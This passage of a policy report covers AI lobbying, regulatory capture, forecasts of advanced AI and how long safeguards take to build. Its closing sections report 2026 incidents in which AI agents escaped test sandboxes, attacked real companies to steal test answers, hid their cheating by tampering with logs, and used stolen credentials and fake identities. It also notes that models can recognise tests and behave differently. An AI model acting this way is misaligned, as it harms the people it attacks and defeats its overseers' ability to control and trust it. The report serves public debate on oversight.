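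This leaves governments to fund research whose benefits no company could keep for itself, and to make every developer take the same precautions so that a careful one doesn't fall behind its domestic rivals. Liability law and compulsory insurance could also make developers pay for more of the harm they cause.

### What the industry spends on politics

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together disclosed spending about $7.5 million on lobbying the US federal government from July to September 2026, nearly 60 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024. They spent roughly half of that in the first nine months of 2026, almost twice CAISI's yearly budget.

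Older technology companies spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that eleven technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million between January and March. Chatham House puts the digital industry's lobbying in Brussels at $175 million for 2025, up by more than half in four years. These larger totals include lobbying about privacy, competition and tax, so they overstate the effort on AI.

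Election spending is bigger still. Much of it goes through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports that before the November 2026 elections, AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. By a separate count, reported in Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress.

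That money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, although Anthropic stipulated that its donations to an associated non-profit could not be spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

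Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, argues that the industry is buying policy and that its donations to Trump's inauguration have already produced clear "returns" in influence over his administration. This is plausible, since Trump has largely given the industry the light regulation that many of its donors wanted. But he also had his own reasons for that policy, including competition with China, so he might have chosen it without the donations.

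The election results offer little sign that money can buy Congress. Sledge counts $21.3 million spent for or against Alex Bores in his New York primary. Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the opponents of regulation gained little. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost.

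Money can influence politicians without winning elections. Sledge describes how the AI groups copied a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a huge fund to punish its critics. A member of Congress who sees a colleague attacked with millions of dollars may quietly drop a bill, and election results would not reveal this. The effect is probably weaker after 2026, now that data centres have made the industry unpopular. By late October only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which suggests they feared their support would hurt candidates more than it helped.

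Companies may have more influence when they appeal to national rivalry, which costs them nothing. Chatham House reports that France and Germany got the EU to weaken its AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models by arguing that strict rules would hurt Europe's competitiveness. When a company warns of losing to China or America, it gives ministers a public reason to adopt policies that also benefit its shareholders.

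### Do companies want rules that suit them?

Sacks makes the opposite accusation, that the leading companies want regulation because it would protect them from competition. His best argument for this charge of "regulatory capture" concerns fixed costs, which "big labs can absorb", as he wrote after Amodei proposed new laws in November. If audits and risk assessments cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, while a start-up with $10 million would have to spend twice its annual revenue.

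The danger of capture therefore depends on who has to comply. In October Sacks objected to a draft bill, which he says Anthropic wrote, that would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he accepts that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. He has a point about fixed thresholds, because if the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $20 million today will cost $5 million in four years, and many more companies will exceed the threshold.

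Lawmakers can avoid much of the cost to start-ups by raising the threshold over time or by exempting small companies. California's law reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Exemptions carry a risk, because small models can be dangerous too, especially if users can download them. The cost to start-ups bears on how to write a law, but Sacks's own concession makes it a weak argument against having one.

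Some of Amodei's other proposals could hurt the leading companies. He suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. If the wait applied only to the world's most advanced model, a competitor six months behind could close half the gap in 90 days, whereas a wait that applied equally to every company would keep the leader ahead. Which version Anthropic supports is therefore relevant to anyone who suspects its motives.

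In September, Amodei asked for an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. That request deserves at least as much suspicion. Competitors who agree to release better products more slowly are doing what a cartel does, whatever their reasons, and customers may pay higher prices as a result. If a slowdown is necessary, it is safer for a public authority to set the pace than for the companies to agree on it among themselves.

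Critics on the left and right share some of this distrust. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and asks whether the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), writing in the *New Republic*, calls Trump foolish for rejecting regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*). The conservative columnist Timothy Carney thinks "regulatory capture" is the wrong term because big business originated the rules (*It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, 2026).

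Both accusations can be true of the same company. At the end of November, Brockman and Sam Altman published a memo calling for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Brockman had also helped to fund the network that campaigns for light regulation. He may have changed his mind, or he may want strict limits on superintelligence and few rules on everything else. Whichever is true, officials need to judge the proposed rules on their merits. Chatham House warns that regulators largely lack the technical staff and computing power to examine the most capable models themselves. A government that won't pay for that expertise will depend on the companies' advice whether or not it regulates them.

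## How does fast technical progress turn a distant risk into a present decision?

A government that expects advanced AI in thirty years can leave most of the preparation to its successors, but one that expects it in three will probably have to deal with it while in office, and may already be too late to build some of the safeguards it wants. In November 2026 several forecasters moved their estimates much closer to the shorter date. They may be wrong, but a government can act without believing them, because the quickest safeguards cost little and work on the slowest has to start years before anyone can be sure the forecasts are right.

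### Thirty years or three

Suppose that advanced AI has the same chance of arriving every year until it does. If the median arrival is m years away, meaning that it is as likely to come before then as after, the chance that it comes within t years is

1 − 2^(−t/m)

A median of 30 years means a chance of about 2 per cent a year, and a median of three years means about 21 per cent.

| | Median 30 years away | Median 3 years away |
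|---|---|---|
| Value kept by a benefit at the median date, discounted at 3% a year | 41% | 92% |
| Chance of arrival within a four-year term | 9% | 60% |
| Chance of arrival within an eight-year lead time | 17% | 84% |

Discounting matters least. The earlier date roughly doubles the benefit's present value, or multiplies it by six at a discount rate of 7 per cent. That could make a marginal project worth funding, but a small testing budget is easy to justify at either date.

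The higher chance of advanced AI arriving within a four-year term affects who has to make decisions about it. If advanced AI had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe when it arrived, the chance of one during the term would rise from 0.09 to 0.6 per cent, a risk many ministers would still take. On the five-year scale that Britain's risk register uses for accidents, the danger would move only from the lowest likelihood band to the second lowest. But there would be a 60 per cent chance that this government, and not a later one, had to decide who may build such systems and when a company may release them.

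Whether a government acts soon enough depends partly on how long its safeguards take to build. If the median time until the risk arrives is 30 years, a safeguard that takes eight years to build has an 83 per cent chance of being ready. Waiting one four-year term before starting lowers that to 76 per cent. If the median is three years, the same wait lowers the chance from 16 to 6 per cent.

Assuming a constant yearly chance is a simplification. Researchers still have problems to solve, so the chance probably starts low and grows. If it starts at zero and rises steadily, the figures for a four-year term become about 1 and 71 per cent, and shortening the forecast changes the decision even more.

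### How the evidence on timing moved in 2026

AI scores on the ARC-AGI-3 test rose very quickly in 2026. The test is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments that an AI system must explore without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March, people could solve every environment, but the best models scored under 1 per cent. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent.

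The test measures how well a system solves a new kind of problem, not whether it could run a laboratory or evade human control. The 30-point gap between the two setups also shows how much a score can depend on the tester's choices. Still, if an official had ordered a one-year study after seeing the March result, the study would have been out of date before it was finished.

Evidence about the speed of AI research bears more directly on when the risk could arrive. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, companies can run many copies of them to help build better systems. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* points out that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced systems, while automation could add the equivalent of millions. Anthropic reported in August that AI completed 26 per cent of its internal research and development work with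 only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

To measure the effect, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sent staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

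That conclusion rests largely on an index that combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

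Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and took no payment, so there is little reason to doubt its good faith. But a government that wants to verify the estimate needs its own access and staff who can use it.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. On 9 November the company said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its share sale, it said that it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where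 the research is heading.

The filing is therefore a company's prediction about itself. Investors may like to hear about fast progress, but a company that misleads them in a prospectus can expect to be sued. The company may even have reached its conclusion late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

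Forecasters reacted quickly. The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development that year. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the group's forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would choose such systems over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, the group's most bullish forecaster saw only even odds of such a system arriving before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would count as advanced AI.

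They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that fit METR's estimate, gives February 2027, partly because it allows for AI speeding up research even more.

Others have also shortened their timelines. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, *'I was seriously wrong'*, 2026). Earlier this year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030 and thinks it could come next year (Patel, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026).

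These forecasts are less independent than they look. METR's report was the largest single influence on the AI Futures Project, and Patel relies on it too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people reconsidering their forecasts because of it. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, several of these forecasts are too early.

Some evidence also suggests that AI systems still lack a good researcher's judgment about which ideas to pursue. Clark's *Import AI 467* describes an experiment in which an AI agent tackled the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission and rejected both attempts. The agent solved the engineering problems but committed too early to narrow lines of research and had trouble abandoning bad ones. Two papers are a tiny sample, and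 developers have released stronger models since. But METR's index doesn't measure the ability to choose what to study, because it covers tasks with clear answers.

Earlier forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) looked back over 18 months and found that superforecasters and AI experts had expected too little, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The *AI 2027* scenario was also too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measured progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent.

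An official can reasonably doubt that advanced AI will arrive next year, but would find it much harder to defend planning as though it were still decades away, as the White House committee assumed in 2016. Officials may not get a clear signal later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

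### Which safeguards take longest?

Governments know more about how quickly they act than about how quickly AI will advance. Each case below is a single example, and another country might be faster or slower. The last two columns use the constant-chance formula to estimate the chance that each safeguard would be ready before advanced AI if work began today.

| Safeguard | Past case | Lead time | Ready, 30-year median | Ready, 3-year median |
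|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring a specialist | Typical US federal recruitment | About 3 months | 99% | 94% |
| Testing body | UK taskforce, April 2023, to AISI's first published results, May 2024 | About 1 year | 98% | 79% |
| State law | California, first bill in 2024 to duties in force in 2026 | About 2 years | 95% | 63% |
| Law across many countries | EU AI Act, proposal in 2021 to power to fine developers of general-purpose models in 2026 | About 5 years | 89% | 31% |
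| High-security biology laboratory | US facility in Kansas, choice of site in 2009 to opening in 2023 | About 14 years | 72% | 4% |
| Treaty with inspections | Chemical Weapons Convention, start of talks in 1980 to entry into force in 1997 | About 17 years | 68% | 2% |

Treaties take longest, partly because engineers would first have to invent a way to check compliance without exposing each side's secrets. A government would have to hire those engineers before they could begin. Hiring is the fastest item in the table, but most of the others can't start without it.

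According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, RAND similarly recommends that the United States spend now to keep its options open, because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. This would include spending on technology for verifying agreements, expertise for regulators, and emergency plans for officials to use in a crisis.

Governments would also need time to prepare to slow AI development. In an open letter in July, AI company employees wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow all the leading developers together (Clark reprints the text). If a government wants to be able to order a pause in 2028, someone has to work out beforehand how to tell whether companies are obeying it.

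Emergencies can shorten some of these times, but the US government's June ban on two Anthropic models relied on existing export controls. A rushed law might take effect before anyone is able to enforce it. Governments will find it harder to act in time if AI research becomes fully automated. In September, AI pioneers and executives warned that the time to act may run out once AI begins improving itself (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*).

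### Is it too late for public money to help?

When forecasters expect the danger sooner, it becomes more urgent, but a government can also do less before it arrives. A sceptical finance minister might ask why the country should fund an eight-year programme that has an 84 per cent chance of finishing too late.

Consider a safeguard that would be worth $100 million on the day advanced AI arrives, and nothing if it isn't ready by then. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, and averaging over the possible arrival dates, it is worth the following today:

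| Time needed to build it | Median 30 years away | Median 3 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $42 million | $68 million |
| 8 years | $29 million | $11 million |

The objection holds only for slow safeguards. When the median moves from 30 years to three, safeguards with lead times shorter than about three years and five months become more valuable, and those with longer lead times become less valuable.

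A government that believes the short forecasts should therefore fund staff, testing and emergency plans before it builds a new laboratory. But few people know how to test the most capable models, so if CAISI's budget grew tenfold overnight, some of the increase might only raise their salaries. That is a reason to raise the budget in steps, starting early.

Safeguards that take years to build still deserve some funding, because nobody knows which median is right. Someone who thinks medians of three and thirty years are equally likely should give an eight-year safeguard about an even chance of being ready in time. A safeguard finished after the deadline may still be useful if each new generation of AI brings a new danger. If a slowdown moved the median from three years to six, the chance of completing an eight-year safeguard in time would rise from 16 to 40 per cent. This strengthens the case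 for a slowdown but doesn't settle it, because delay also has disadvantages.

### Forecasts that keep moving

Another reason for officials to be cautious is that the same forecasters have changed their dates several times. A chart by the forecasting company FutureSearch shows three *AI 2027* authors moving their dates later during 2025, then two of them moving theirs earlier again in early 2026. That spring, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo brought his median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported almost no change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they were "somewhat more confident" in their forecasts, but less than three months later they made their largest revision of the year.

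Lifland and colleagues were right to change their minds when the evidence changed. But the size of the November revision is hard to reconcile with their model. Even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would by now be speeding up progress as much as they infer from METR's report. Either something quite unlikely happened or the model's forecasts were overconfident, and they say they do not have a firm explanation.

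These changes can damage politicians' credibility. A minister who announces that superhuman AI is coming in 2027 will look foolish in 2028 if it hasn't come, even if the forecast gave it only even odds. Voters already doubt long-range promises, and the next warning may then be easier to dismiss. The year in the name of the group's scenario makes this worse, because people remember a year far better than a range of probabilities.

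So a government shouldn't tie its budget to a predicted date. It can fund the measures that look worthwhile whether the risk is three years away or thirty, which include most of the quick ones, and decide in advance which evidence would make it do more. A second independent measurement of research speed, at another company, would be good evidence, and would add much more than another forecast based on the same METR report.

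### What if the effects spread slowly?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who objected to estimates of extinction risk, have also questioned whether fast technical progress means fast change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new methods, building products, and the slow process in which organisations adopt those products and change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Hospitals and power companies have good reasons to be even slower. On this view, AI will transform the economy over decades, even if its test scores rise quickly.

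This fits some of what has happened so far. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study that found AI had increased how much code people produced but not how much software they released. If most jobs and public services change that slowly, governments can learn as they go and have much less reason to rush through a law on, say, automated teaching.

The argument is weaker for the dangers that worry Lifland and his colleagues. The first user of an automated AI researcher is the company that built it, which needs no persuading and has few old habits to change. Anthropic's jump from 1 to 26 per cent took five months. A criminal who wants help with a cyber-attack doesn't need institutional approval to use the software, and a system that escaped from its developer could do harm without anyone choosing to adopt it.

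Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI system's abilities matter less than its power to change the world, which people can limit by controlling what it may do and what it can access. They also expect defenders to use AI as readily as attackers. That may hold for banks and large software companies, but a small water utility would be slow to adopt the defences, as it is with other technology. Governments are slow to adopt things too, so slow adoption delays the safeguards as well as the technology.

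Even so, the disagreement affects a modest budget less than one might expect. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to monitor how people use AI and how it fails, fund research on its risks, and make society more resilient whatever happens. A finance minister who accepted their whole argument would still have good reason to hire more testers this year, but much less reason to start negotiating a treaty.

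## When have governments paid to prevent a disaster that had not yet happened?

Several times, governments have paid to prevent a disaster before it did mass harm. The United States searched for dangerous asteroids and stockpiled drugs against a flu pandemic, many countries cut production of chemicals that destroy ozone, and most governments repaired their computers before the year 2000. In each case officials could measure at least part of the danger, which they can hardly do yet for loss of control over AI. In 2026, AI models from several companies broke into real computer systems during security tests. The break-ins alarmed policymakers in Washington, but by early December Congress had passed no law in response.

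### Four dangers that got money early

The American search for asteroids owes a lot to a comet that hit Jupiter in July 1994. Astronomers watched its fragments leave dark scars, the largest about as wide as the Earth. Congress had already asked NASA to study the threat of an impact on Earth, and now it wanted a plan. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. It met that goal around 2011, having spent only about $4 million a year for most of that time. The budget rose to $40 million in 2014, partly because the Obama administration wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid, and has grown a great deal since.

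When NASA began searching for dangerous asteroids, nobody had tried to deflect one. NASA first did so in 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. The mission cost about $325 million. NASA can't prove that any of this has saved a life, since no large asteroid found so far is likely to hit the Earth in the next century. But it can measure its progress by counting the asteroids it has found. Congress told it to find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres by 2020, and by then it had found about 40 per cent.

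Ozone in the upper atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy this ozone. British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica in May 1985. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which was meant to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and governments later turned it into an almost complete ban. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that delegates set the Antarctic hole aside during the negotiations because scientists had not yet explained it.

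It helped that controlling CFCs was expected to cost the United States far less than the damage it would prevent. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which regulated CFCs at home, put the long-run cost to the country at about $21 billion and the benefit at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided deaths. It estimated a benefit of about $1.4 trillion even if the United States acted alone, so the country did not need to wait for others. Rich countries also set up a fund to help poorer ones switch to substitutes. The evidence of success is better here than in the other cases. Measured levels of CFCs in the air are declining, and scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. In a simulation led by NASA scientists, a world without controls lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065.

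The date of the year-2000 computer fault was known in advance. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 00 as 1900 and miscalculate a pension or stop a machine. Programmers had known this for decades, but the US federal government was late to organise its response. Congressman Stephen Horn gave departments school-style grades for their progress, and in February 1998 President Clinton set up a council under John Koskinen to oversee the repairs. The federal government spent about $8.5 billion, and the Commerce Department estimated that the country as a whole spent about $100 billion.

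Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, which could mean either that the repairs worked or that people had exaggerated the danger. Sceptics point out that Italy and Russia did much less and also had few failures, but those countries relied less on computers and could use fixes that suppliers elsewhere had already made. Engineers who set clocks forward on test systems had seen real faults, so some of the repairs were necessary, although nobody has shown that it was necessary to spend $100 billion on them.

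In 2005 the H5N1 strain of bird flu was killing about half the people known to have caught it, although it rarely spread from person to person. Hurricane Katrina had just embarrassed the US government, and President George W. Bush had been reading a history of the 1918 pandemic that summer. In November he asked Congress for $7.1 billion. Within eight months Congress had provided about $6.1 billion, mostly for the health department to stockpile antiviral drugs and expand vaccine production.

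H5N1 did not cause a pandemic, but a different flu did in 2009, and the preparations only partly worked. The government had drugs to hand out, but most of the vaccine arrived after infections had peaked that autumn. The 2009 flu was also much milder than the one Bush feared, so it did not fully test the plan.

### After the scare

Congress had spent heavily on preparing for health emergencies once before, after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, but it then let the funding shrink. The main federal grant for state and local preparedness fell from about $940 million a year in the early 2000s to $675 million in 2020, and the equivalent grant for hospitals fell from about $515 million to $275 million, before adjusting for inflation. In 2009 the government gave out some 85 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that protect health workers, from the national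 stockpile. It never replaced most of them, and it had about 12 million when Covid-19 arrived.

Even a real disaster doesn't reliably persuade governments to pay to prevent the next one. Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, and Congress spent trillions of dollars on relief. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed a $65 billion plan to prepare for the next pandemic, and the following year it asked for $88 billion over five years. Congress provided only a small fraction of either sum.

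AI testing could suffer in the same way. A government can buy masks again in a year or two, if factories don't already have too many orders. But if a testing centre loses its specialists to industry, new staff would need years to build up the same knowledge of how earlier models behaved.

### What AI has and lacks

The early cases had several things in common, and AI shares only some of them:

| Danger | Could officials measure it? | Did they have a remedy? | Was there a deadline? | Who was in charge? |
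|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Yes, by tracking orbits | They could search, but had not tested deflection | Congress set one | NASA |
| Ozone loss | Yes, from the ground and the air | For some uses of CFCs | The treaty set one | Environment agencies |
| Year-2000 fault | Yes, by setting clocks forward | Yes | Yes | Each department, under Koskinen's council |
| Pandemic flu | They could count cases, but not predict mutations | Drugs, and a slow vaccine | No | US health department |
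| Loss of control over AI | Only some warning signs | No | No, and forecasts disagree | Britain's science department; in the US, several bodies |

The first steps against all these dangers were affordable, as they are for AI. The asteroid programme is the most useful precedent, because NASA started paying to look for dangerous asteroids 24 years before it tested a way to deflect one. Spending on tests of AI models is similar. But unlike asteroids, which follow predictable paths whether or not anyone is watching, some AI models can recognise a test and behave differently.

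The ozone treaty shows that governments can regulate before a full remedy exists. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s and resumed it when regulation looked likely. A law requiring AI developers to demonstrate control of a system before releasing it might similarly prompt research into control. But chemists had good reason to expect that substitutes existed, and no one can be as confident that there is a reliable way to control advanced AI.

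To learn why governments acted, a researcher can't look only at cases in which they did, but also needs cases with the same features in which they failed to act in time. Before Hurricane Katrina, engineers knew that a strong hurricane could flood New Orleans and how to build better levees, and the Army Corps of Engineers was responsible for building them. In July 2004 officials rehearsed their response to such a flood. Thirteen months later the levees failed, and more than a thousand people died. So a measurable danger, a known remedy and an agency in charge are not enough to make a government act in time. A deadline doesn't seem essential either, since preparations for bird flu received billions of dollars without one.

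### Shocks and policy windows

Some political scientists pay more attention to timing. John Kingdon argued in 1984 that governments adopt a new policy when three things that usually develop separately come together: officials recognise a problem, someone has a worked-out proposal, and the political mood is favourable. He called the short period when this happens a policy window.

Thomas Birkland later studied focusing events, the shocks that can open such a window. These are sudden, rare events that cause harm or suggest greater harm is possible, and officials and the public learn about them at almost the same time. One of his cases was the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for well over a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months of the spill. Birkland also found that a shock has less effect when no organised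 group is ready to use it. Earthquakes led to more debate about prevention than hurricanes did, partly because scientists and engineers had long campaigned for earthquake safety.

The theory is easy to apply in hindsight, because people can say the window was open if a bill passed after a shock and the politics were wrong if it failed. The events of 2026 are a fairer test because several bills already existed when the shock came.

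### The break-ins of 2026

On 11 July 2026 an AI system attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for storing and sharing AI models. Ten days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo from the policy research group IAPS. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some safeguards reduced, in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. They attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, Fortune (2026) reported.

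Chris Painter, METR's president, later gave senators more detail (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs.

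OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, and the company later found a fourth. An outside firm, Irregular, had built these tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database.

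Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, since the models said they were in a simulation. In a later, fuller assessment, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had discounted strong evidence that the internet was real. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 episode with clearer signs that it was not a simulation, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The diagnosis matters for policy because a government can deal with a badly connected test by requiring better network security, but that won't change how a model behaves once it gets out.

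Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during tests run by Irregular. The exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real company. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used publicly available credentials in the other two, but stopped when it identified the companies as real. A Meta model was involved in a similar breach.

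On 28 July Britain's AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and found that in 10 of 122 runs of one test an agent had acted against real people or organisations. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One agent used fake identities to try to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that block hacking. It knew of no resulting harm.

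All of these models were doing hacking exercises without their usual safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence about ordinary use. The incidents also fall far short of loss of control in the sense Bengio and colleagues use, because people could still stop the systems. But they make the risk somewhat less speculative, because officials now have a few cases of models attacking real targets without authorisation and can check whether newer models do it less often. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

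### Did the shock change policy?

Members of Congress reacted within two days of OpenAI's announcement. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a dangerous model. Six House members from both parties proposed compulsory security audits for the most powerful models. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) also quotes Senator Mark Warner, who had suggested testing by the National Security Agency before the incident became public. He now presented the incident as proof that he was right, as Kingdon would expect of someone with a ready-made proposal.

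The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing (MLex, *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident*, 2026). In letters, 51 House Democrats pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for explanations and called for hearings (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue" AI on 30 September, but Sam Altman declined to appear.

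Eleven AI bills cleared committee during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes a Congress without a consensus and a president opposed to regulation. In Kingdon's terms, there was a recognised problem and proposals to address it, but the politics were unfavourable. The incidents had also done little visible damage. The *Exxon Valdez* left oil on hundreds of miles of coast, where it could be filmed, while most of these break-ins went unnoticed even by their victims until the companies told them.

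The White House accord of 29 September addressed some of the same failures by asking for internal controls and outside audits. The break-ins alone don't deserve the credit for it. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that senators had called for rules on 10 September after those warnings. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown two days later. With so many warnings in one month, no one can say which moved the president.

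The accord is at least becoming more specific. In early December the six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor and form a team to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. But the commitments remain voluntary, with no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

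Officials have disagreed about what kind of problem the incidents revealed. House Democrats called them "no ordinary cybersecurity incidents" in a letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), and the Kill Switch Act covers a "loss-of-control scenario". The British government described the danger more narrowly in October, when it announced new money for AISI and a biosecurity laboratory. Hürriyet Daily News connects the package with the break-ins, but the government statement it quotes refers to "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". At the Senate hearing, much of the discussion was about the wider danger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told senators that the incidents were "our warning shots" and that companies might automate AI research entirely within two years.

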